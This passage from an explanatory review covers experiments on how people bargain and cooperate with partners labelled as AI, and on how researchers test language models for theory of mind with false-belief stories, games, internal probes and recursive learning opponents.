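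The gap remained even when all three players joined the deal. In these deals, players labelled AI earned about 15p less than the others when only one player had that label, and 8.5p less when two did. The last player to join usually got the worst terms, but players labelled AI were no more likely to join last. After accounting for joining order, they still received about half a point less.

The gap also depended on which label was in the majority. Over all rounds, it was 22.3p in groups with two players labelled human and 11.7p in groups with two labelled AI. A lone player labelled AI faces two people who can each choose an opponent labelled human instead. When players labelled human had one opponent with each label and made a two-player deal, they made it with the opponent labelled human 63% of the time. For players labelled AI, this figure was 53%, not reliably different from an even split.

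The researchers gave participants one of two descriptions of the AI. Some read that their group might include AI agents trained on human play. Others read that some human players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was 16.0p with the first description and 14.8p with the second. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough that delegation could have halved the gap or widened it by two fifths, but there was little sign of the clear reduction the researchers had predicted.

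At the end, 204 of the 2,227 people who answered the question (9.2%) said they had doubted that the opponents shown as AI really were AI. Such doubt probably shrank the gap. For instance, if the doubters had ignored the labels completely, a gap of about 17p among everyone else would have produced the observed 15.4p. Some people may have begun to doubt only because they were asked.

### Other reasons to treat a machine worse

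The bargaining experiment shows that a label can change how people treat a partner. It doesn't show that the players credited the AI with less intent, because the low offers could have several other explanations.

One possible reason people treat machines less considerately than they treat other people is that they don't feel guilty about taking advantage of a machine, as de Melo, Marsella and Gratch put it in the title of a 2016 paper. Guilt requires a victim, so someone who thinks an AI acts on purpose but can't suffer may still feel free to keep most of the points when dividing them with it.

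This explanation does not easily account for low offers under delegation, where a person loses out if the AI's share is low. In Fu and colleagues' experiment in Osaka, responders rarely refused an AI's unfair offer if another person might receive the AI's points, which suggests that people take such a person into account when they notice one. The bargaining players may not have noticed, because they read about delegation before the game but saw only the label "AI" during it. Harm to another person is also easier to overlook when making a low offer than when refusing one.

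People may also be more willing to exploit a machine. Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but returned the AI's cooperation less often and exploited the AI more. They cared less about reciprocating, even though they didn't regard the AI as hostile or unpredictable.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri looked for exploitation by comparing how many points players kept in two-player deals. Players kept 5.37 points on average with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one. This difference would be significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.044) but not in the stricter two-sided test they reported (p = 0.089). It is weak evidence of exploitation, and it covers only the deals players reached, so it leaves out cases where a player pushed an opponent too hard and lost the deal.

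Another possibility is that people apply different norms to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked participants to rate how socially appropriate a decision is when a person makes it and when a language model makes it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. This gave them a reason to report what they thought most people would say, which is how Niszczota and Antoniou define a norm.

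In September 2025, 1,153 British adults rated every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game for appropriateness. They rated the equal split most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven splits, those giving the recipient £0 to £7, as less appropriate when the model chose them. The drop was largest for a gift of £4, at about a third of the gap between adjacent answers on the four-point scale.

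Participants judged the model more harshly than a person. If they had thought of it as a device without intentions, they might have excused its selfish splits, as people tend to excuse a roulette wheel. But their harsher judgment doesn't show that they credited the model with greater intent, because a person had handed the decision to it and they may have been judging that person. That would also explain why participants found even an equal split less appropriate when it came from the model.

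A month later, 1,505 American adults rated refusals in the ultimatum game. They thought it no less appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer than for a person to do so. They also rated refusing a model's offer as more appropriate than refusing the same offer from a person, but this difference was reliable only for offers of more than half the money. For unfair offers, which people usually refuse, whether a model or a person proposed the split had no clear effect on the ratings. People therefore seem willing to let a machine enforce fairness, and they don't excuse its unfair offers more readily than a person's.

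These ratings concern what a model may do and when people may refuse its offers. They provide less information about what people owe an AI partner, so they can't fully explain the low opening offers in the bargaining experiment. A full explanation would require asking participants how appropriate it is to offer an AI 2 points out of 12.

Players may also have made low offers because they expected an AI to accept them, a strategic choice that does not require a lack of concern for the partner. The players labelled AI were ordinary people, so if this expectation was wrong, experience should have corrected it. Such mistakes are part of the prediction gap, which should shrink as people get to know a partner.

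The evidence on this is mixed. The researchers found no clear change in the gap between the labels over the ten rounds. In groups with two players labelled AI, the gap was smaller in the last five rounds (0.19 standard deviations) than over the whole game (0.35). In groups with two players labelled human, it was slightly larger (0.63 compared with 0.59). Among players labelled human, the extra amount they offered to human opponents grew by about 0.05 points a round.

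However, a persistent gap doesn't rule out the expectation, because low offers can confirm it. Suppose a player labelled AI is offered 2 points and knows that the other two players can close the deal without her. She has good reason to accept. The proposer sees the "AI" accept a low offer and makes another in the next round, although a person labelled human might also have accepted it in the same position.

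People may also like machines less. Zhou and colleagues pooled four studies of games that measured likeability, and found that people rated machines much lower than humans (*g* = −0.825). A player who has to leave someone out of a deal may leave out the opponent she likes least, whatever she thinks of its intentions.

### When people treat a machine as well as a person

Wang and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of whether worse treatment goes with less attributed agency, because they measured both. They had 1,152 participants play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. Before choosing, the partners exchanged two rounds of messages, in which they could promise to cooperate. Participants knew whether they were dealing with people or with machines. The machines ran on language models of 2024, which the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair.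 A fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest but gave its own slightly more weight. (A journal version of the study appeared in 2026.)

| Agent | Human cooperation, compared with human pairs | Rated agency, compared with humans | What the agent did after promising to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No significant difference (*d* = −0.11) | Similar | Occasionally defected |
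| Cooperative | Lower (*d* = −0.52) | Higher | Always cooperated |
| Selfish | Much lower (*d* = −0.97) | | Often defected |

The *d* in the table is another measure of difference in standard deviations, almost the same as *g*.

Participants cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with other people, yet rated these agents higher for agency, trustworthiness, likeability and fairness. They also cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with the fair agents, and again rated the cooperative agents higher for agency. In both comparisons, it would have been wrong to infer from participants' lower cooperation that they attributed less agency to the cooperative agents.

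The agency scale includes taking responsibility for one's actions, so people may have rated the cooperative agents highly because they kept every promise and seemed dependable, rather than because they seemed to act with more intent. This weakens the result, but it doesn't justify inferring low attributed agency from poor treatment. Defending that inference would require a better measure of intent on which the cooperative agents score below humans.

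Believing that a partner feels less is evidently not enough to make people treat it worse, so it doesn't explain the pattern either. Participants rated all three kinds of agent below humans for experience, but they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with people.

The best predictor of how much participants cooperated was how much they thought others in the same condition cooperated. Participants who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those in human pairs. With cooperative agents, the estimates fell into two groups, perhaps because some participants expected others to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents established a norm of cooperation. But participants gave these estimates after playing, and people often assume that others behave as they do, so some of the link may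 exist because participants' own choices influenced their estimates.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. The agents that never broke a promise were the cooperative ones, which also had different instructions and wrote different messages. Any of these differences might have affected how people treated them, so the finding doesn't show that an agent could gain cooperation by occasionally cheating.

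The gap may not have closed, even with the fair agents. Participants reached more agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with other people, but in general they broke their promises more often with agents than with people. Cooperation totals can therefore be similar even when people feel less obligation to agents. The human partners also behaved differently from the agents, so the partner label was not the only difference between the conditions.

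Mutzner and colleagues varied only whether one player in a group of four was labelled as an AI or a human. The label made almost no difference to how much people contributed to a public good, even though participants tended to see the AI-labelled player as a tool rather than a teammate. They did find it trustworthy and fair. After the group game, each participant played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone said to be from the group, and the label made no clear difference there either. Excluding the 44 participants (18.6%) who had doubted the description of their group didn't change the conclusion.

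The rules of the public goods game may explain why the label mattered so much less there than in bargaining. When a player contributed 100 tokens, the researchers multiplied them by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the three people and the program, so each received 37.5. A player who withheld those tokens to deny the AI its share would also have denied the two other people 75 tokens in total. In the bargaining game, a player could offer the AI less and keep the difference or give it to the other person. People could therefore contribute just as much to the public good when a partner was labeled an AI, even if they cared much less about the AI.

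Mutzner and colleagues instead attribute the result to the feedback, which showed only the group's total. Both explanations fit an experiment they cite by Makovi and others (2025), in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment by other players didn't close the gap unless players could also reward each other. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping two other people in the group and showing what each player gives. If players still contributed as much with an AI in the group, concern for the other people would be the more likely reason.

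## What it would mean for a machine to have theory of mind

Experiments with partner labels test their human participants, so researchers who want to know whether a machine can work out what people believe and want have to test the machine itself. They first need to decide what would count as success.

### Matching the answer or the process

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about language models to two standards that researchers tend to mix up. They describe theory of mind as a mapping from a person's observed actions, A, to the mental states behind them, M. An observer who sees Sally walk to the basket uses some mental process, *f*, to infer that Sally wants the chocolate and thinks it is there. A model given the same story arrives at its own answer, M′, by its own process, *f*′. The model meets the standard of behaviour matching if M′ agrees with M. Computation matching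 also requires *f*′ to be the kind of process that people use.

A program could, for example, answer multiplication problems without multiplying, by looking up each answer in a long stored table. For the problems in its table, it would match a person who knows how to multiply.

Hu and colleagues' other example is the mirror test, in which a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead, the researcher concludes that it recognises its reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising its reflection. The test would still be useful for children, because they aren't programmed to respond this way.

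*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a similar case in chess. A program called Maia learned from the games of human players. When a position offers several sensible moves, Maia predicts the player's choice about half the time, without reasoning about what the player is thinking.

Computation matching is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about what *f* is. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to work backwards from an action to a belief. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place, or they may read mental states directly from visible cues. They may also act without considering mental states at all. Van der Meulen and her co-authors point out that someone who opens a door for a colleague may have considered what the colleague wants, or may always open doors out of habit.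 A machine that faithfully copied the human process would sometimes act from habit too.

Hu and colleagues still prefer computation matching, because theory of mind makes so many behaviours possible that no one could test them all. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) instead treats acting as if one had a skill as the same thing as having it, as long as the performance holds up when the questions change.

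### The argument from a passed test

In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models two kinds of false-belief story. One kind was like Sally's. In the other, a character finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what the character believes is inside. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the tasks don't measure theory of mind.

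That choice leaves out a premise. In full, the argument goes:

1. The false-belief task measures theory of mind in people.
2. A task that measures an ability in people also measures it in language models.
3. The model passes the task.
4. Therefore, the model has theory of mind.

More than twenty years before anyone gave the false-belief task to GPT-4, Bloom and German argued that it isn't a good measure of theory of mind even in children. To pass, a child has to follow the story and understand the question, so she may fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. She may also show theory of mind in ways that don't involve false beliefs.

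The psychologist Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, argued that a task that works for people need not work for models. According to Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, he thinks we can accept the measures as valid and still be sceptical of a model that passes them.

This position is consistent because the same test can be good evidence about a child and almost no evidence about a language model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that children with theory of mind pass 90% of the time and children without it pass 10% of the time. If a child has a 50% chance of having the ability, a pass raises that to 90%. A language model, however, has probably read many versions of the Sally and Anne story. If a model without theory of mind would pass 80% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same, a pass raises the probability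 only from 50% to 53%.

Ullman also questioned whether the models really pass. In 2023, he made small changes to the stories that should have changed the answer. When the popcorn bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would believe it contained chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests in the models' defence that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag and may not realise what it lets people see. But the altered story states that "you can see what is inside", so the model didn't have to work this out.

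In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. People also did worse on Ullman's altered stories than on the originals, though still better than the models. The alterations were therefore less trivial than they looked, so a model's mistakes on them are weaker evidence that it lacks an ability people have.

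### Newer models and altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested four 2025 models that can reason step by step before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with reasoning turned off. All of them got full marks on stories like Sally's. On second-order versions, which ask what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

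The researchers then wrote new altered stories, because Ullman's might have been in the models' training data. A model earned a full mark for each answer if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half a mark if the reasoning was nearly right or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table separates two stories that almost every model got wrong from the other five.

| Model | Five altered stories (10 questions) | Two stories with a flower in plain view (4 questions) |
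|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

In one of the five stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues think models often have what they need to solve such stories but don't reliably find the right reasoning, and that training in step-by-step reasoning makes them more reliable.

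The two stories that the models got wrong involve a flower. In one, Adu leaves it on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower when he comes back. The models answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice that the flower is in plain view.

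The story's wording may also have contributed to the models' mistake. It states that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room" while he was away, and then asks where he will look. A reader could easily take the statement as a hint that he has a false belief. Without people's answers to the same story, it isn't clear how serious the models' mistake was. But in its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and didn't consider what Adu could see, which suggests it recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer.

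Larger collections of questions give less favorable results. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine existing theory-of-mind benchmarks. A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6% across the benchmarks, higher than two models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna (70.9%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (65.4%). GPT-5.6-Luna did better than GPT-3.5 on long chains of beliefs about beliefs (64.9% compared with 55.8%), but GPT-3.5 did better on several other benchmarks.

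A 2023 model matches a 2026 one on average, but this may reflect the questions more than the models. It doesn't show that theory of mind in language models has stood still for three years. The strongest models of autumn 2026 weren't among the twelve, and the language models had to reply with just the label of an option. The questions also have flaws. Chung and colleagues removed 50 of them because the stories left out an event on which the right answer depended.

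### What else a test score can measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A model can do well on a theory-of-mind test without having theory of mind, or do badly for unrelated reasons.

The most obvious threat is that a model has seen the questions before. Hu and colleagues worry especially about "training away", in which researchers publish a story that a model gets wrong, the company includes it in further training, and the model then gets it right. This is like adding an entry to the multiplication table, because the model's process for answering hasn't changed. The risk is greatest with commercial models that companies can update without announcing what they changed, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, which stay fixed.

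New questions help only if a model can't answer them the same way it answered the old ones. The AGENT benchmark tests whether a model can apply the same principle in a different situation. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on a scene with a hole in a barrier. A model that has learned that people avoid needless effort should predict that the character will go through the hole, but one that has learned only about bridges and pits has no basis for a prediction. Success on this test is still only evidence of behaviour, but it is harder to explain by memorised answers.

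A model can also rely on cues in a story. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because people usually keep forks there. A story's wording can also give away the answer or suggest a wrong one. In one altered story, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe him. But the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect someone in the story to be confused.

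A false-belief test needs matching stories in which the character's belief is true. A model that always named the object's old location would answer every false-belief question correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs, but it would be wrong whenever the character had watched the object move. De Haan and colleagues cite another team's results for OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, on reworded Sally-style stories. At its highest effort setting, the model answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions. The false-belief score alone would therefore badly overstate how well o3-mini tracked beliefs.

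Altered stories can create the opposite problem by making a model fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. The more twists a researcher adds, the more the model has to remember and the more it needs to know about things like transparent plastic, so a failure may reflect its general reasoning or its knowledge of materials. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions that make the same demands without involving a mind, and comparing models with how people actually perform rather than assuming people would get everything right. They accept that a developer might want the hardest possible test for a product that could harm its users, but a scientist who wants to know whether a model has a particular ability needs a test that isolates it.

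### How much the statistics of language explain

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how much of people's false-belief reasoning could come from patterns in language. If a model trained on text responded to false-belief tasks just as people do, language alone could in principle explain the human ability. They tested 41 models with openly available parameters, including models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families.

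The researchers used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half the versions, David sees her move it. The researchers also varied the wording of the last sentence, which location the story mentioned first, and which it mentioned last, so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating the most recently mentioned location.

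Rather than asking the models a question, the researchers stopped the story at a point such as "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the probabilities that each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. If a model gave "garage" 30% and "fridge" 10%, it favoured the old location by three to one. A model that takes David's knowledge into account should favour the garage more strongly when he hasn't seen the wine being moved than when he has.

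Only 14 of the 41 models reliably did this. The average model favoured the right location in 56.4% of the passages, where guessing would give 50%, and the best reached 74.5%. The 613 people who had each completed one passage for an earlier study were right 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues also used each model's probabilities to predict people's answers. For every model, the predictions improved a great deal when they also took into account whether the character had seen the move.

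In these models, language therefore explains some of the human effect but not all of it. Larger models might close the gap, because accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The best model had 13 billion parameters, so on that trend one with 130 billion would roughly match people. But when the researchers tried larger models, including several with about 70 billion parameters, the best reached only 73.4%. They left out the leading commercial models and measured only the first word each model would produce, with no chance to reason beforehand, so the results don't show what a reasoning model of 2026 can do.

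They did find one effect that was just as strong in people as in a typical model. Both were more likely to choose the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". One possible reason is that writers often use "thinks" when somebody may be wrong. The old location is the right answer in a false-belief story and the wrong one in a true-belief story, so a test that used only false-belief stories and the word "thinks" would make models look better than they are. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that the effect persisted in OLMo 2 throughout the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, even as its performance in other conditions improved.

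A model could still have theory of mind even if patterns in text explained all of its success. The patterns would explain where the ability came from, and a system might learn from text to keep track of beliefs. Children also seem to learn some of their theory of mind from language, for instance from hearing words like "know" and "believe".

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows her opponent will play rock should play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume a language model will take this step from prediction to action, though people take it for granted. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They object that inferring theory of mind from a passed test treats a model like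 a person, whose actions we can expect to fit her predictions.

The measure of literal theory of mind is how often a model's predictions are wrong. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, which is how much less the model earned than the best possible player would have against the same partner. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, the best player wins 1 point every round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so her regret is 1 point a round.

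Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against opponents who always made the same move. They used separate prompts to ask the models to predict the opponent's move and to choose their own. The table also includes a simple program that counts the opponent's past moves and learns which reply works best.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
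|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the original's reasoning, predicted poorly but played slightly better than the counting program. When the opponent's move depended on the model's own previous move, it lost 0.91 points a round. These models are old, so we can't infer from these figures how current models perform. But the results show that a model can be good at either predicting or playing without being good at the other, so each has to be tested separately.

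The counting program does very well on both measures, but no one would say that it infers beliefs or desires, so it is unclear whether the game tests theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, whether or not the player has any model of a mind. Under the computation matching standard, beating an opponent who always plays rock is no evidence of theory of mind, so researchers need opponents that a player can't beat by counting.

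Failing a test can also be misleading. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, which move its partner was about to make. It no longer had to predict anything, yet it still lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as the counting program. At least part of its trouble must have been with working out the payoffs or using a long record of past rounds. Hu and colleagues want tests to avoid such extra demands, and a short story makes fewer of them.

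Story tests are also worth keeping because literal theory of mind could be enough for some uses. Someone preparing for a negotiation may only want an AI to tell her what the other side wants, so she can decide for herself what to do. Riemer and colleagues reply that she would probably like a recommendation too, and that people increasingly let AI systems act for them. They also consider the milder view that adaptation is just one more thing to measure, which wouldn't make the existing tests "broken". They defend the word by arguing that a good score could persuade someone to trust a model with decisions it can't handle. This is a good reason not to rely on story tests alone, but it doesn't make their results meaningless.

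Stories can also test whether a model uses what it has inferred. The SimpleToM benchmark separates questions about what a character knows from questions about what she will do and whether her behaviour makes sense. In Chung and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% of the SimpleToM questions right, no better than guessing between the two options. A researcher can't tell from that overall score which kind of question the model got wrong more often, but could find out by scoring each kind separately, without having the model play a game.

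### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study how a model reaches its answers by examining its internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. A researcher could train a small program, called a probe, to read from the model's activity where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If the probe succeeds, the model contains the distinction between Maxi's belief and the chocolate's real location, which the test depends on.

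A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A powerful enough probe may also have learned to solve the story itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To check whether the model uses the information, the researcher can change the activity that seems to represent Maxi's belief from "blue" to "green". If the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps to produce the answer.

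If the model reasons from beliefs, the change should also alter its explanation of why Maxi went to the green cupboard, and it should no longer predict that he will be surprised to find the chocolate there. If only the one answer changed, the researcher might have found a link between a story and a word rather than something that works like a belief.

Van Duijn and colleagues found few studies of theory of mind that examine a model's internal workings. In 2024, one team reported that it could read the beliefs of different characters from a model's activity and change the model's answers by altering that activity. Such work requires access to a model's parameters, so most of it uses small models and narrow tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues list no internal evidence for models acting as agents. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) investigates how models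 keep a character's belief apart from the facts. It uses stories designed so that a model can't succeed by copying a phrase, naming the last location or recognising a standard test.

Evidence from inside a model could rule out some explanations of a good score. A model that had only memorised stories shouldn't contain a representation of belief that works in new ones. But Hu and colleagues warn that researchers still have to decide what would count as a belief before they can search for one. They suggest using psychologists' models of how people infer beliefs and goals to guide the search. A match would show that the language model works like the psychological model, but whether it also works like a person would depend on whether the psychologists are right.

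## Measuring how deeply a player models its opponent

To test whether a player does more than count its opponent's moves, researchers need an opponent that detects and exploits counting. Devaine and colleagues built a series of such opponents for hide-and-seek, each modeling the kind of player below it in the series.

### Recursive learners

A level-0 player tracks how often its opponent picks each option, without attributing any beliefs to the opponent. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and works out what the opponent expects it to do. A level-2 player allows that its opponent may be at level 0 or level 1, and learns which from the opponent's moves. These levels resemble the ones in the guessing game, but here the players learn about each other from round to round.

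*Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, which used the same learners, gives the formulas. Suppose the hider is a level-0 program. It keeps an estimate *m* of how strongly the seeker leans towards the tree, where 0 means no preference, and converts this into a probability *p* that she will look there:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*))

It also keeps a measure *v* of how uncertain it is about *m*. After each round, it sets *a* to 1 if she looked behind the tree and 0 if she looked behind the wall, and updates both numbers:

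new *v* = 1 / [1/(*v* + *d*) + *p*(1 − *p*)]

new *m* = *m* + new *v* × (*a* − *p*)

The difference *a* − *p* is the prediction error, and *v* determines how far the estimate moves in response. The volatility *d* is how much the program assumes her habits drift between rounds. If *d* is close to 0, the program ends up tracking how often she has picked each place. A larger *d* gives more weight to recent rounds.

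The hider then favours the place where it doesn't expect her to look:

chance of hiding behind the tree = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2*p*)/*β*))

The smaller *β* is, the more reliably the program picks the better option.

Now let a level-1 seeker play against this hider. She does the same calculation from the hider's side and looks wherever it is more likely to be. To keep the example short, suppose she already knows the hider's settings, which are *m* = 0, *v* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2. (The example also leaves out a correction that pulls *p* somewhat towards 50% when the program is uncertain.)

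In round 1, *p* is 0.5, so she can only guess, and she looks behind the tree. The new *v* is 1/(1/1.5 + 0.25) = 1.09, and the new *m* is 1.09 × 0.5 = 0.55. The hider now estimates a 63% chance that she will look behind the tree again, so it will hide there only 21% of the time.

So she looks behind the wall in round 2. The new *v* is 1/(1/1.59 + 0.23) = 1.16, and *m* falls to 0.55 − 1.16 × 0.63 = −0.19. The hider's forecast for the tree drops to 45%, so its chance of hiding there rises to 62%.

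In round 3, she goes back to the tree. The new *v* is 1/(1/1.66 + 0.25) = 1.18, *m* rises to −0.19 + 1.18 × 0.55 = 0.45, and the forecast for the tree goes up to 61%. Her best choice in round 4 is the wall.

| Round | Hider's forecast that she will look behind the tree | Chance that it hides there | Where she looks | Chance that she finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Tree (a guess) | 50% |
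| 2 | 63% | 21% | Wall | 79% |
| 3 | 45% | 62% | Tree | 62% |

The seeker keeps switching because the hider expects her to repeat her choices. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations, level-1 players also tended to alternate, while level-0 players tended to copy their opponent's recent choices.

A real level-1 player doesn't know *d* and *β* at the start. She learns them in much the same way as the hider learns her habits. After each round, she compares the hider's move with the chance she had given it, and shifts her estimates of the settings in the direction that would have made her forecast better:

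new estimate = old estimate + *λ* × uncertainty × sensitivity × prediction error

Sensitivity is how much the forecast would change if the setting changed slightly. The weight *λ* is the probability that the opponent is at the level in question. For a level-1 player it is always 1, because she considers only one kind of opponent. A player at level 2 or above has to update *λ* for each level below her own, using Bayes' rule:

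new *λ* = *λ* × (chance this level gave to the move) / (the same product, summed over all the levels)

For example, suppose a level-2 hider initially thinks the seeker is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. If a level-1 seeker would now look behind the wall 80% of the time and a level-0 seeker only 40%, seeing her look there raises the hider's estimate of the probability that she is at level 1 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

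Each level has its own values for the same two parameters, volatility and *β*, so when researchers fit these models to people's moves, a higher level can't fit better just by having more parameters.

### The same game as hide-and-seek and as gambling

Devaine and colleagues had people play as seekers against learners at levels 0, 1 and 2, and against a program that chose at random but with a 65% bias towards one option. Each game had 60 rounds, and players had 1.3 seconds to choose in each. The participants played all four programs twice. In one half of the experiment they thought they were looking for other people in the room, and in the other half they thought they were choosing between two slot machines. The researchers left out three people who did very badly on a memory test and analysed data from 26.

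On average, participants made 1.79 more right choices than wrong ones in a game of hide-and-seek (51.5% correct), and 1.28 more wrong than right in a casino game (48.9% correct). The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

In hide-and-seek, people beat the level-1 learner and broke even with the level-2 learner. In the casino game, they lost to both. The largest gap between the two versions was against level 1. People did equally well in both versions against the biased random program, so they probably weren't just trying harder when they thought their opponent was human. This argument is weakened by the lack of a significant result when testing whether the effect of the story depended on the opponent (p = 0.35).

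The researchers also compared 13 models of how people might have chosen their moves, along with a purely statistical description of those moves. Mentalizing models best explained the choices in hide-and-seek, while non-mentalizing models best explained those in the casino game. In hide-and-seek, level-2 players seemed about twice as common as level-1 players, and level-3 players were very rare. *Theory of Mind* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, examines why evolution hasn't produced deeper reasoners. Devaine and colleagues argue that, in theory, both competition and cooperation limit how deep a level of reasoning is worth having, and the mix of levels they estimated was close to the one they had predicted.

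Devaine and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to make sense of intentional behaviour unless they take the intentional stance from the start, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. Most people think a slot machine doesn't respond to their choices, so participants in the casino game had no reason to look for a response. Afterwards, most said they had looked for patterns over time in that game, whereas in hide-and-seek they had tried to adapt to their opponent. Perhaps a player only needs to think that the other side is responding to her, which she could also think of a machine. The experiment had no condition in which participants knew they were playing a program that adapted to them.

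Participants also always played hide-and-seek first, so they may have been tired during the casino game. Practice should have helped them, as the researchers point out, but it may not have made up for the fatigue.

*Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* addresses the problem of order by mixing the two stories in a varied order across the 16 games each participant played. It compared 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. The non-autistic participants again did better when they thought their opponent was human, and this time the improvement was clearly limited to games against the level-1 and level-2 learners. The autistic participants did equally well under both stories. They lost to the level-1 and level-2 learners but did better than the non-autistic participants against level 0.

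Lack of interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for their losses. The researchers also varied the top prize between $10 and 1 cent, which made no difference to either group. They suggest that the autistic participants were "not unwilling, but rather unable" to use what they knew about their opponent's incentives. One game with 1.3 seconds for each choice is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

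The choices of most autistic players fitted a single rule, called influence learning. An influence learner tracks the opponent's moves as a level-0 player does, but adjusts its forecast for the likely effect of its own moves on the opponent. In simulations, this rule beats level 0 and loses to level 1 and above, as the autistic players did. The researchers place it between levels 0 and 1 and describe it as a shortcut that doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Devaine and colleagues had classed the same rule as mentalizing, so how many people count as mentalizing depends partly on how researchers classify the rules.

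Devaine and colleagues also checked whether people who do well in these games do well on other tests of theory of mind. They gave their participants three standard tests, an empathy questionnaire, and three tests of more general skills such as working memory. None of the scores predicted how well the participants played. The games may measure something that the usual tests miss, or 26 people may have been too few to show a connection.

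### Language models in the player's seat

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two such games to compare 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models. Each run was one game played by a separate copy of a model. Between August and October 2025, they tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

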